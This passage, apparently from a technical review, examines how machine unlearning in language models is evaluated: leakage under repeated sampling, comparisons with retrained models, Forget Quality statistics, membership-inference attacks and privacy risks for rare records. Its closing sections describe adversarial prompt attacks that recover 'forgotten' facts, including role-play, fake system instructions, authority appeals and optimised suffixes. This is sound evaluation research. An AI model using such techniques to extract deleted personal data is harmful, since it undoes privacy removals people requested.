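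The table gives the TOFU results for unrestricted sampling (temperature 1 and top-p 1). Because the entailment score is yes or no, leak@128 is the expected share of questions for which at least one of 128 sampled answers leaks information.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | Difference from retrained model at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (trained on all authors) | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 | +0.264 |
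| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 | +0.213 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.764 | +0.142 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 | +0.123 |
| Retrained (never saw the 20 authors) | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 | 0 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 | −0.020 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 | −0.070 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.149 | −0.473 |
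| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 | −0.581 |

BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that ranks the goals of forgetting and retaining instead of adding their losses together, and LoUK is a method designed to need little computation. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single answer, but it leaks on more questions when each is sampled 128 times. A test with one sample per question would therefore have favoured LoUK, even though BLUR-NPO is the better choice if users may ask the same question many times.

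As in the experiments on Phi-1.5, sampling hardly changed the average leak rate. With NPO, the model leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. The average changed little because two shifts nearly cancelled. Questions that were clean under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%. A persistent user can still extract more by sampling repeatedly, because one revealing answer to each question is enough.

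The graded scores on the MUSE news questions rose further. NPO's score rose from 0.23 at k = 1 to 0.94 at k = 128, close to the original model's 0.97, and BLUR-NPO's rose from 0.12 to 0.79.

### One unlikely token

Unlearning can make a model unlikely to produce the first token that reveals a secret, but still likely to produce the rest once that token has appeared. Reisizadeh and colleagues illustrate this with a news question about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. They drew 500 answers from an unlearned model and examined those that gave the price. After the pound sign, the model assigned the correct next digit a probability of about 18%. After "£45.5", it assigned the final zero a probability of 86%.

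Only two of the 500 answers contained the price, so these percentages are averages over two cases. A rate of two in 500 would still produce at least one leak in 128 attempts about 40% of the time. The final step is also weak evidence of memory, since any model trained on enough prices will predict a zero after "£45.5". One would have to compute the same probabilities in a retrained model to separate memory from general knowledge of how prices look, and the earlier digits would be the informative ones.

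### Why top-p mattered more than temperature

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that as they drew more answers, leakage on TOFU stayed almost flat at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, but rose clearly at a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 1. One question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date in 1930. With both settings at 0.2, the most revealing of 128 answers from the NPO model gave a wrong name, Amos Golan. When the researchers raised only top-p, to 1, the 128 answers included the right name, Moshe Ben-David.

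This is because a low top-p can exclude a token that is likely but not the most likely, while a low temperature only makes it less likely. Suppose that, at the point where the name begins, a wrong name has a probability of 0.5, the true name 0.3 and another wrong name 0.2. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most likely name, so the true name cannot appear. A temperature of 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling, which leaves the true name with about 7%, so it is nearly certain to appear at least once in 128 answers.

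The comparison between top-p and temperature depends partly on the values chosen. A top-p of 0.2 amounts to greedy decoding wherever the most likely token has a probability of at least 20%, while a temperature of 0.2 is low but still allows any token to be sampled. So top-p may not matter more than temperature in a product that keeps top-p between 0.9 and 1. On MUSE, raising the temperature alone increased leakage, although top-p again had the larger effect.

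### The retrained model also appears to leak

The retrained model's training data did not include the 20 authors, so it cannot have remembered the answers. Yet with 128 attempts per question, its score rises from 0.169 to 0.622, meaning that the judge accepted at least one answer for 62% of the questions.

Some of these answers must be guesses. TOFU questions ask about things like an author's genre or gender, which have a limited number of plausible answers, and the model had learned from the other 180 authors what such answers look like. Others may be mistakes by the entailment model, since even a low rate of false positives adds up over 128 samples. Answers to the news questions can also be guessed. One question asks which number will replace 666 on a bus route to the Polish town of Hel. The retrained model gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 answers, which is not a surprising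 guess because the question includes the old number.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure success by how close the curve stays to zero, and conclude that almost all existing methods fail. The retrained model also fails by that standard. Its average leakage increased the most, from 8.3% to 16.8%, when they switched from greedy decoding to sampling. Leakage rose by no more than two percentage points in any other model in that comparison, and fell slightly in most of them.

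Subtracting the retrained model's score shows that repeated sampling reveals memory that a single answer understates, but much less than a rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests. The original model's lead over the retrained model, a rough measure of what it learned from the data, is 0.119 at k = 1 and 0.264 at k = 128. NPO's lead is 0.037 and 0.123, so it keeps about 31% of the original model's lead in a single answer and about 47% over 128 answers. Gradient difference keeps about 80% at k = 128. BLUR-NPO and LoUK end up slightly below the retrained model.

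Subtracting the retrained model's score can understate leakage, because a high baseline leaves little room above it. If NPO leaks on every question that the retrained model guesses, its extra 12 percentage points come from the remaining 38% of questions, so it leaks on about a third of those. Averages can also hide leaks when the two models leak on different questions. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model overall, but when asked for the main subject of the invented author Ji-Yeon Park, it gave the correct answer, leadership, within 128 attempts at a temperature of 0.8. The retrained model's most revealing answer was psychology. A score at or below the baseline can therefore combine real memory on some questions with unusually good suppression on others. Finding the remembered answers requires comparing the two models question by question, with the same number of samples and the same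 judge.

### Attempts to reduce leakage under sampling

Scholten and colleagues proposed a way to make the model give nearly the same answer each time it is asked a forget-set question. Their method adds a penalty to the NPO loss for high entropy on these questions, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. It also adds a small reward for entropy on the retain set, so that other answers stay varied, and sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in an answer exceeds 0.9. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the spread of scores shrank towards zero as the penalty grew, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

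This makes a greedy test more reliable, because the sampled answers now resemble the greedy one, but the greedy answer may still be harmful.

In the later study the penalty did not help. Leakage from NPO with the entropy term rose from 0.246 at k = 1 to 0.764 at k = 128, slightly worse than NPO alone and growing about as fast with k. But Reisizadeh and colleagues did not fully test the proposal. The loss they describe has neither the reward for varied answers on the retain set nor the temperature rule. They also trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate Scholten and colleagues used. The resulting model leaked on 25.2% of questions even under greedy decoding, compared with 19.0% for plain NPO, so it had forgotten less to begin with. The result is evidence against relying on an entropy penalty, but it does not show how the complete method would have done on the same model.

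In RULE, the remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, the developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. The developer then samples 20 answers to each forget-set question and adds to the forget set any that the entailment model counts as leaks. Next, the developer trains the model on the enlarged set for five epochs (passes through the data), and runs the whole cycle three times. A similar procedure adds correct answers to the retain set. Combined with gradient difference, RULE reduced leak@128 on TOFU to 0.041, and the model's score on the retain set rose from the original 0.369 to 0.397.

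That is a large effect, but the same entailment model selects the leaks for training and scores the result, on the same 400 questions. If the model misses some kind of leak, RULE doesn't train against it and the evaluation doesn't count it. The MUSE experiment is a better guide in one respect, because the researchers had GPT-4o write separate questions for training and confirmed that none overlapped with the test questions. Applied to a model unlearned with BLUR-NPO, RULE lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68, but the score for a single answer rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the retain-set score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so the separate questions may not be the only reason for the weaker result. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Reisizadeh and colleagues call RULE an "initial step".

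The TOFU score of 0.041 is also far below the retrained model's 0.622. This is excellent suppression, but the model fails to behave as if it had never seen the data, because a model without the data would have guessed right much more often. If a question has two possible answers, a user who knows that the model never gives the true one can work it out by elimination. The leak score does not distinguish this case from a model that answers with nonsense, which reveals nothing.

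Partial model collapse avoids training against the true answers. It repeatedly samples several answers to each forget-set question, uses a separate model to choose the preferable one, and trains on that choice. It reached 0.149 at k = 128, but its retain-set score fell to 0.235, well below the original model's.

### Clean scores from broken answers

On the multiple-choice questions of WMDP, NPO scored 26% at every setting and every sampling budget up to k = 128. With four options, that is about what blind guessing gives in one attempt, but a model that guessed afresh each time would pick the right letter at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. The flat curve means that the attempts hardly differed, so the model was not meaningfully choosing among the options, though such a curve looks like the robust forgetting that the other methods lacked.

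Reisizadeh and colleagues confirmed this by adding a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The NPO model favoured it 94.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for RMU and 12.4% for the original model. In free-form answers, the NPO model replaced key words with rows of asterisks or drifted into unrelated text. When asked in which country the fungus that produces aflatoxins contaminates most peanuts, it returned stray symbols and an instruction to write a product description for a kitchen appliance. The judge found no leaks because the output contained nothing about the subject.

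The researchers describe this as over-forgetting, but a caption in their appendix calls NPO a robust unlearning method on WMDP based on the same examples. Gibberish doesn't support that claim, because a damaged model may still hold information it can't express, and a model never trained on the subject would give fluent wrong answers. The examples support only the claim that NPO suppresses the information for these prompts while making the answers worse. A leak score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether the answers make sense.

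RMU behaved more like the methods on the other benchmarks. Its free-form answers leaked almost nothing with temperature and top-p at 0.2, but with both at 1 they leaked more as k increased. Its multiple-choice score also rose with k, but this is hard to interpret because choosing letters at random would have the same effect. The free-form results are more informative, and they also include cases where the model picked a wrong option and then revealed correct information in its explanation.

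### Sampling the questions as well

All of these experiments keep the wording of each question fixed, but Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025) sampled the wording too in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*. They used NPO to make Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's fictional authors, then asked for the full name of one born in Kuwait City on a certain date in 1956. The model gave a wrong name, Rashed Al-Kuwaiti. When they asked for the "complete name of the imaginary author" and wrote out the date, it gave the correct name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

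Cheng and colleagues' procedure has a language model rewrite each question in several ways, samples several answers to every version and pools the scores. Many rewrites were poor tests because they drew out less information than the original wording did. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for a way to pick the good ones without knowing the answers in advance. Estimated leakage tended to be higher when the unlearned model assigned more probability to its own answers, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 for most TOFU questions. They therefore keep a rewrite only if the model assigns, on average, at least as much probability to its answers as it does for the original question.

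They applied this to the same Harry Potter model that Scholten and colleagues had tested. Some questions now had leak probabilities above 0.6, which sampling answers to the original wording had not revealed. A question can therefore look moderately safe after a thousand answers to one wording and still leak more than half the time when rephrased.

The filter is designed to favour revealing questions, so the result is a stress test, not an estimate of what an average user would see. It also needs the model's token probabilities. The bounds that Cheng and colleagues adopt from the earlier work may be too low, because answers to the same rewrite are not independent.

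Cheng and colleagues also propose a remedy that pushes the model's internal representation of a forget-set question towards a random vector and away from the original representations of a few rewrites of the question. On Llama-2-7B, its upper bound on average ROUGE-L was 0.081, half the best alternative's 0.162. As with RULE, the training resembles the test, because the same sampling procedure produces the rewrites for both. A ROUGE-L score that low is also ambiguous, because it may reflect meaningless output, which the random vector is meant to produce and which shares almost no wording with the reference. A fluent wrong answer would usually share some.

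### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most seven billion parameters, very small by current standards. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, repeated the sampling test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They applied six unlearning methods and drew five answers per question at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. They used real facts from Wikidata and facts from the Harry Potter books instead of invented authors. They report how many apparently forgotten answers came back in at least one of the five attempts.

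For direct questions after NPO, the share was 49% on the 8-billion-parameter model, 30% on the 14-billion model and 39% on the 32-billion model. After gradient ascent, it was 42%, 18% and 83%, respectively. Across all methods, it ranged from 4% to 96%. The lowest figure came from the 8-billion model, after a method that also halved its performance on a set of reasoning tasks. The failure of greedy tests is therefore not limited to very small models. The figures do not show whether size makes forgetting easier or harder, since Qian and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each method and model.

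In 14 of 18 comparisons, the model recovered more answers when the question required it to combine several facts, for example by asking for the continent where a person held citizenship instead of the country. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning blocks the direct route to a fact but leaves the connected knowledge intact. Guessing could explain part of the result. Five random guesses among six continents include the right one about 60% of the time, and the judge is told to accept any response that contains the true answer, so a response that lists several candidates can pass.

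The study has no retrained model for measuring how often this happens. Producing one would mean training a large model from scratch without any document that contains the facts. The recovery rates show that the answers can still be obtained, which is enough to refute a claim of suppression at these settings. Without a retrained model for comparison, they do not show how many of those answers the models remember.

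## Comparisons with a model that never saw the data

To test a claim that a model is now as it would be if it had never seen certain data, a tester needs to compare it with a model retrained without that data, or with a substitute for the retrained model. Otherwise, the tester can't tell remembered answers from lucky guesses that a retrained model would also make.

### The reference model is also random

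Retraining on the same data with different seeds produces different models, because the seed sets the order of the training examples and, when a model is trained from scratch, its starting weights. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give an example from TOFU in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They asked three models, retrained without the 20 authors and with different seeds, for the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of those authors. The models gave the answer "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. None had seen the true answer, so these differences are due to chance.

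Retrained models differ from one another, so an unlearned model can't match all of them, and a tester shouldn't require it to match a particular one. A better test measures how far apart several retrained models are, then checks whether unlearned models are further from them than that. The test also needs several unlearned models, because unlearning processes its data in random order and starts from an original model whose training also involved randomness.

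The number of training runs limits what such a test can show. Suppose a tester has three unlearned and three retrained models, and every unlearned model scores higher on some measure than every retrained one. Even if unlearning had worked perfectly and the six scores fell in random order, the two groups would separate completely in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10% of the time. With five models of each kind, this would happen in 2 of 252 arrangements, or less than 1% of the time. Asking the same models more questions doesn't help, because it only measures those models more precisely.

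Cho and colleagues use retrained models with three seeds in this way. Their measure, FADE, draws 100 answers to each question from the retrained model (r) and 100 from the unlearned model (u), and compares the probabilities that both models assign to them:

FADE = average over r's answers of log(P_r / P_u) + average over u's answers of log(P_u / P_r)

FADE is zero if the two distributions are identical. FADE between two retrained models shows how much difference chance alone produces, and none of the five unlearning methods tested on TOFU came close to that level. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further from the retrained model as unlearning went on. When asked about the father's profession, the model treated with gradient ascent only repeated the word "narratives".

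A large distance between an unlearned model's answers and a retrained model's answers refutes the claim that the unlearned model behaves as if it had never seen the data. It is poor evidence that the model retains any of the data, because gibberish is also far from a retrained model's answers. Several unlearned models scored worse than the original model, which retained all the facts.

### How Forget Quality works

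TOFU's own comparison, Forget Quality, needs only one retrained model. It starts from a number for each question, the truth ratio. For every question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the correct answer and write five wrong answers in the same style. For Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase names historical fiction and one of the wrong answers names romance. The truth ratio is

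R = (average over wrong answers of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrase | question)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens. The exponent turns an answer's probability into a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training answer unusually likely. If the typical probability per token is 0.6 for the paraphrase and averages 0.3 for the wrong answers, R is 0.5, which suggests that the model favours the truth. A model with no relevant knowledge should have ratios nearer 1.

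The tester calculates R for every question with both models, which gives two lists of ratios. For each list, let F(r) be the share of questions with a ratio of at most r. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max over r of |F_unlearned(r) − F_retrained(r)|

If half of the unlearned model's ratios lie below 0.8 and a fifth of the retrained model's do, D is at least 0.3. The test gives a p-value, the probability of getting a D at least this large if both lists were random draws from the same distribution. Forget Quality is that p-value. Many papers report its logarithm instead, for which the best score is zero.

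The test easily detects a complete failure to forget. On the 400 questions of the 10% split, Maini and colleagues compared a retrained Llama-2-7B with one trained on every author and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of their four unlearning methods reached a p-value of 0.05 on the 1% split, even after ten epochs.

### Why a high p-value does not show that two models are the same

A low p-value is evidence of a difference, but a high p-value means only that the test did not detect one. A test with few questions can easily miss a difference, and the 1% split has only 40 questions, covering two authors.

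Suppose an unlearned model has the same truth ratios as the retrained model on 28 of these questions and remembers the other 12 perfectly. Changing 12 values out of 40 can't move the curve by more than 12/40, and a gap of that size has a p-value of 0.054, so the model passes at the usual threshold of 0.05 even though it retains 30% of the forget set.

A model can also score much higher and still remember some of the data. Gupta and colleagues report Forget Quality above 0.91 for several methods, although adversarial prompts on the 1% split still recovered much of the information. With the 40 questions in that split, a gap of 5/40 (12.5%) gives a p-value of 0.92. The same gap across the 400 questions in the 10% split would give 0.004.

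To show that two models are close, a tester needs an upper bound on the true gap, just as a tester who sees no leaks needs an upper bound on the leak probability. If the n questions are a random draw from a larger pool, applying the DKW inequality to both curves gives a cautious bound of D + 2√(ln 80 / (2n)) at 95% confidence, where D is the observed gap. The last column of the table shows this bound for D = 0.

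| Questions in the forget set | Largest gap that passes at 0.05 | Forget Quality at a gap of 12.5% | 95% upper bound on the true gap if D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (1% split) | 30% | 0.92 | 47% |
| 200 (5% split) | 13.5% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 400 (10% split) | 9.5% | 0.004 | 15% |

Researchers still use the metric on small forget sets. *TULIP* (2026) applies it to 20 questions about a sales contract, and a gap of 8 in 20 would pass.

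Even with a larger forget set, a remembered fact and an over-suppressed one can cancel out, because the test ignores which question each ratio came from. With enough questions, the test will also detect differences between two retrained models, since different seeds give slightly different distributions. A tester can check for this by running the test on two retrained models first.

The result also depends on the wording of the reference answer. After Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the 1% split, the log Forget Quality score rose from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still reproduced training answers word for word. When they scored the original answers instead of the paraphrases, the score fell to −31.05. A rise in the score therefore can't be read as partial forgetting, although −5.03 is still a clear failure.

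### Membership inference, item by item

In a membership inference test of unlearning, an attacker receives a model and an item and has to decide whether the model learned and then unlearned the item or never saw it. With equal numbers of each case, guessing is right 50% of the time. If unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, no attack can do better. But an attack that scores 50% doesn't prove that the distributions are the same, because the attack may be weak.

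Many evaluations use a population attack, which applies one rule to all items, such as "the model saw this item if its loss is low", meaning that the model gives it a high probability. But easy items have a low loss in every model, including those that never saw them, and strange items have a high loss even in some models that trained on them. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) compared the best population attack they could find with an attack that sets a separate rule for each item.

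The U-LiRA attack relies on shadow models, which the attacker trains in the same way as the target. The attacker trains some of them on a given item and then makes them unlearn it, and trains the others without it. The attacker records the probability p that each shadow model assigns to the correct output, converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a bell curve to each group's values. The attacker then checks which curve makes the target model's value more likely.

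Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of a standard set of 50,000 pictures. They made 40 unlearned versions of each classifier, with different forget sets of 200 pictures, for 10,240 in all. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. Before unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. Against the two best unlearning methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the population attack, whose accuracy fell below 55%. The population attack alone would make unlearning look nearly successful.

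Even U-LiRA's average accuracy can hide the people most at risk. If an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 forgotten records with certainty and guesses on the rest, it is right 50.5% of the time. In these experiments, every unlearning method made some forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. The two best methods also made more than half of the pictures that nobody had asked to delete easier to identify, possibly because unlearning trained the model on them again.

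Chance also affects whether U-LiRA identifies a particular picture. In one experiment, 100 target models had unlearned the same picture and differed only in the order of their training data. U-LiRA correctly identified the picture in 90 models and missed it in ten. A tester with only one unlearned model could have had one of those ten.

The same approach worked on a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones: random strings, invented private details and false statements. They tried to unlearn one group at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private details or the false statements. Each estimate used only ten shadow models that had unlearned the items and ten that had never seen them. The original model had memorised every planted item, so ordinary training data may be harder to identify.

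*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (USENIX Security, 2025) introduces another item-by-item attack, RULI. It uses 90 shadow models and includes vulnerable items in the forget set, since a random selection would contain few of them. It measures efficacy (whether the item's influence is gone) separately from privacy (whether an attacker can tell that the item was once in the training data). RULI succeeded more often than earlier attacks against unlearning methods that had appeared to protect privacy well.

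### Planted minority records

The vulnerable items are likely to be among the rare records, because models tend to memorise unusual examples more strongly. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested this with emails from the energy company Enron. In the emails' phone numbers, Houston's area code (713) appears 135,307 times and Allentown's (484) appears once.

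They compared forget sets of equal size, each 1% of the training data. One contained random emails with phone numbers. Another contained the same emails with the area code changed to 484, so that nothing else differed. A third contained real emails with the rarest area codes. They scored each with PrivLeak, a measure from the MUSE benchmark:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

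AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random forget-set item as more likely to be training data than a random unseen item. A PrivLeak of zero means the attack does equally well on both models. The table shows results for a loss-based attack on GPT-2.

| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rare area code | Real emails, rare area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
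| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |

SCRUB pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. Langevin unlearning adds noise during both training and unlearning.

Wei and colleagues conclude that measured leakage is at least 20% higher for minority records in most cases, across six unlearning approaches, two language models and three data sets. This is a relative increase. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, an increase in leakage from 0.093 to 0.144 raises the attack's AUC from about 0.55 to 0.57. The rare area code raised leakage by 49% before any unlearning and by 50% after SCRUB, so SCRUB left the difference mostly unchanged.

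One exception is an attack on GPT-2 in which gradient ascent leaked only 7% more for the real rare emails than for random ones. Another is Llama-2-7B, where gradient ascent scored −0.56 for random emails and −0.43 for the altered ones, so the random emails were easier to tell from unseen data. The researchers suggest reporting the worst of the three results, so that the measure works whichever group is more exposed.

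### How suppressing a fact can reveal it

Those negative scores mean that the unlearned model assigns a lower likelihood to forgotten emails than to emails it was never trained on. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, a PrivLeak of −0.56 corresponds to an AUC of 0.22. An attacker can reverse the rule, treat unusually unlikely emails as the forgotten ones, and reach an AUC of 0.78.

Unlearning can expose a fact by making it much less likely than it would be in a model that never saw the data. Suppose that retrained models give Anna Weber's true address and each of 50 other plausible addresses a probability of about one in 100,000. After aggressive unlearning, the other 50 keep that probability, but the true address falls to one in a trillion. It will almost never appear in a sampled answer, but an attacker who can read the token probabilities will spot it immediately because it is so much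 less likely than the others.

Refusals can also reveal a deletion. When one method trained a model to refuse, a typical answer to the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was that the subject was outside the model's understanding. Cho and colleagues found that a retrained model would almost never give this answer, because it would guess a profession. A user who sees a model guess about most obscure people but decline to answer about a few can infer who asked for deletion, though not what the deleted records contained.

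Unlearning is hard to stop at the right point because items reach it at different times. In the PaLM 2 experiment, one method hid the random strings best after two epochs, but by the tenth they were as easy to identify as before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues tried removing each string from the unlearning data once its probability had fallen to the average for models that never saw it. Many probabilities kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to make all random strings unlikely, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

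### Testing the metrics themselves

With so many measures in use, it helps to try them on models whose history is known. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 metrics this way, using a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and TOFU's 10% split.

One study defines a metric's faithfulness as its ability to tell models that have the knowledge from models that lack it. The test used 30 models trained on the forget-set facts in forms such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 trained on similar data without those facts. Faithfulness is the probability that the metric scores a random model from the first group above a random one from the second. ROUGE reached 0.79, where chance would give 0.5, so the two groups' scores still overlapped substantially. None of the 60 models had gone through unlearning, so a metric could do well on this test and still miss knowledge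 that an unlearning method has hidden.

The robustness test addresses that gap by making two kinds of change to unlearned models that pass according to a metric. Quantization stores the weights with less precision, which adds no knowledge, so the metric's score should not rise. After relearning on the forget set, the score should rise no faster than it does for a retrained model. ROUGE's robustness scores were 0.93 for quantization and 0.48 for relearning.

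Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) repeated the test on 150 unlearned models in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* to evaluate their own metric, which examines internal activity. They objected that the robustness scores penalised only an apparent return of knowledge. Quantization can also damage a model's writing, which lowers ROUGE without removing any knowledge, so they penalised changes in both directions. The table gives their results for five of the 12 original metrics.

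| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |

Extraction strength, the best of the 12 metrics, measures how little of an answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Min-K uses only the least likely tokens in a text. The truth ratio was the most faithful of the 12, so it separates models that never learned the facts from those that did. But it did badly on relearning, which makes it risky as the only evidence about a model that may still contain the facts without producing them.

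These rankings may not hold for other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images and text. BLEU, a measure of word overlap, ranked first overall and ROUGE-L second. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison was the most faithful metric but less robust than the truth ratio.

### When retraining is unaffordable

These comparisons are practical only when the model is small or first saw the forget set during fine-tuning. Guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition suggested training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, which Maini and colleagues considered infeasible for large language models.

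A developer who can't afford even one retrained copy can test the unlearning method instead of the actual deletion. The developer fine-tunes the model on invented records, unlearns them, and compares the result with copies fine-tuned without those records. Fine-tuning costs less than full retraining, so the developer can repeat the test with several random seeds. Like TOFU, this test only covers facts learned in fine-tuning, and facts from the original training may respond differently to unlearning. Results from running the whole experiment on a smaller model may not carry over either, since larger models may memorise more.

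Before the original training, a developer can write, say, 2,000 invented records, add 1,000 chosen at random to the training data and keep the rest out. After the model has been made to unlearn the first group, a tester checks whether it treats the two groups differently. Random selection makes the unused records a fair control, so the test needs no retrained model. The result applies to the average planted record in one model and is weak evidence about a particular person's data. The test is also unavailable for models already trained without such records. Real documents from after the training period are a poor substitute for the unused records, since a model may treat them differently simply because they describe newer events.

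Testers have also tried to detect forgetting without a reference model. *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli's entry in a February 2026 competition, trained classifiers to tell from a model's token scores whether it had retained a fact, forgotten it or never seen it. Their macro-F1, which averages performance across the three categories on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 to 0.33 when they combined several questions about one person, and 0.28 to 0.29 for single facts. The competition's baseline did slightly worse. Random guessing among three equally common categories would score about 0.33, so these classifiers can't yet replace a retrained model. They also need labelled examples of forgotten and never-seen facts, which an outside tester would rarely have.

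## Experiments with adversarial prompts

A tester can estimate how likely a given prompt is to make the model leak the information by sampling repeatedly. In an adversarial test, the tester also searches for the prompt most likely to cause a leak among all those an attacker might write.

A search for adversarial prompts can refute a claim of suppression but can't prove one. If a prompt gets Anna Weber's address out of a model that should have forgotten it, and the tester has ruled out hints and lucky guesses, suppression has failed. A search that finds no leak covers only the prompts tried, so the result means little unless the tester reports how many there were, what feedback guided the search and when it stopped.

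### How the searches work

In a common automated design, a second language model writes candidate prompts, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The second model then revises the prompts that scored highest. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) ran such a search on one-billion-parameter Llama models that had unlearned 20 of the authors in the TOFU benchmark. Asking each of the 400 forget-set questions once, directly, produced leaks on 0% to 4.75% of them across seven unlearning methods. The highest rate for any method was 45.25% with 1,000 sampled answers per question and 60% with the search.

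The search produced a higher leak rate than sampling for every method, but it also had more attempts, with up to 4,220 prompts per question. The extra attempts probably explain only part of the difference, because doubling the number of samples from 500 to 1,000 raised the leak rate by at most four percentage points, while the search led by between 6.5 and almost 19 points.

In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge for 55.2% of questions by optimising a string of text that follows the question, without access to the unlearned model's parameters. They also built this kind of attack into the unlearning process and report that it made unlearning over 53.5% more effective. However, a model trained against one kind of attack may still fail against another.

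*Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) generates reasoning steps about a forgotten fact with a helper model that can still produce the fact, then turns the steps into questions. Of the resulting prompts, 62.5% recovered Harry Potter facts from a Llama model that had unlearned them.

These percentages aren't comparable because Rybak and colleagues report the share of questions for which at least one prompt worked, while Sinha and colleagues report the share of prompts that worked. If exactly one of 4,000 prompts works for each question, the attack success rate is 100% by the first measure and 0.025% by the second.

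### The UMass Amherst and Microsoft study

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, published a test of four fine-tuning methods on one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The forget set was the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% split. Two of the methods were NPO and RMU. The other two, SimNPO and AltPO, are related to NPO. SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the original model, and AltPO adds a reward for plausible alternative answers.

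The researchers used eight families of prompts: role-play, appeals to authority, fake system instructions, direct questions, hypothetical framings, multiple choice, structured reasoning and text completion. A second model wrote the prompts, then revised and retried any that failed. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 according to how much of the reference answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

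The average attack success rate was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU. The original model, before unlearning, scored 87.5%. Yet NPO, SimNPO and AltPO all had a Forget Quality above 0.91.

Direct questions succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, and for three of the four methods they did better than the average of all eight prompt families. This suggests that strategic prompting contributed less than Microsoft Research's blog post about the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), implies when it attributes the result to researchers who "changed the questions and used strategic prompts". Appeals to authority and fake system instructions reached 82.5% to 90%, while multiple choice reached only 45% to 70%. Small differences mean little, because one question makes up 2.5 percentage points of a family's score. The gap between NPO and SimNPO comes from six responses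 out of 320.

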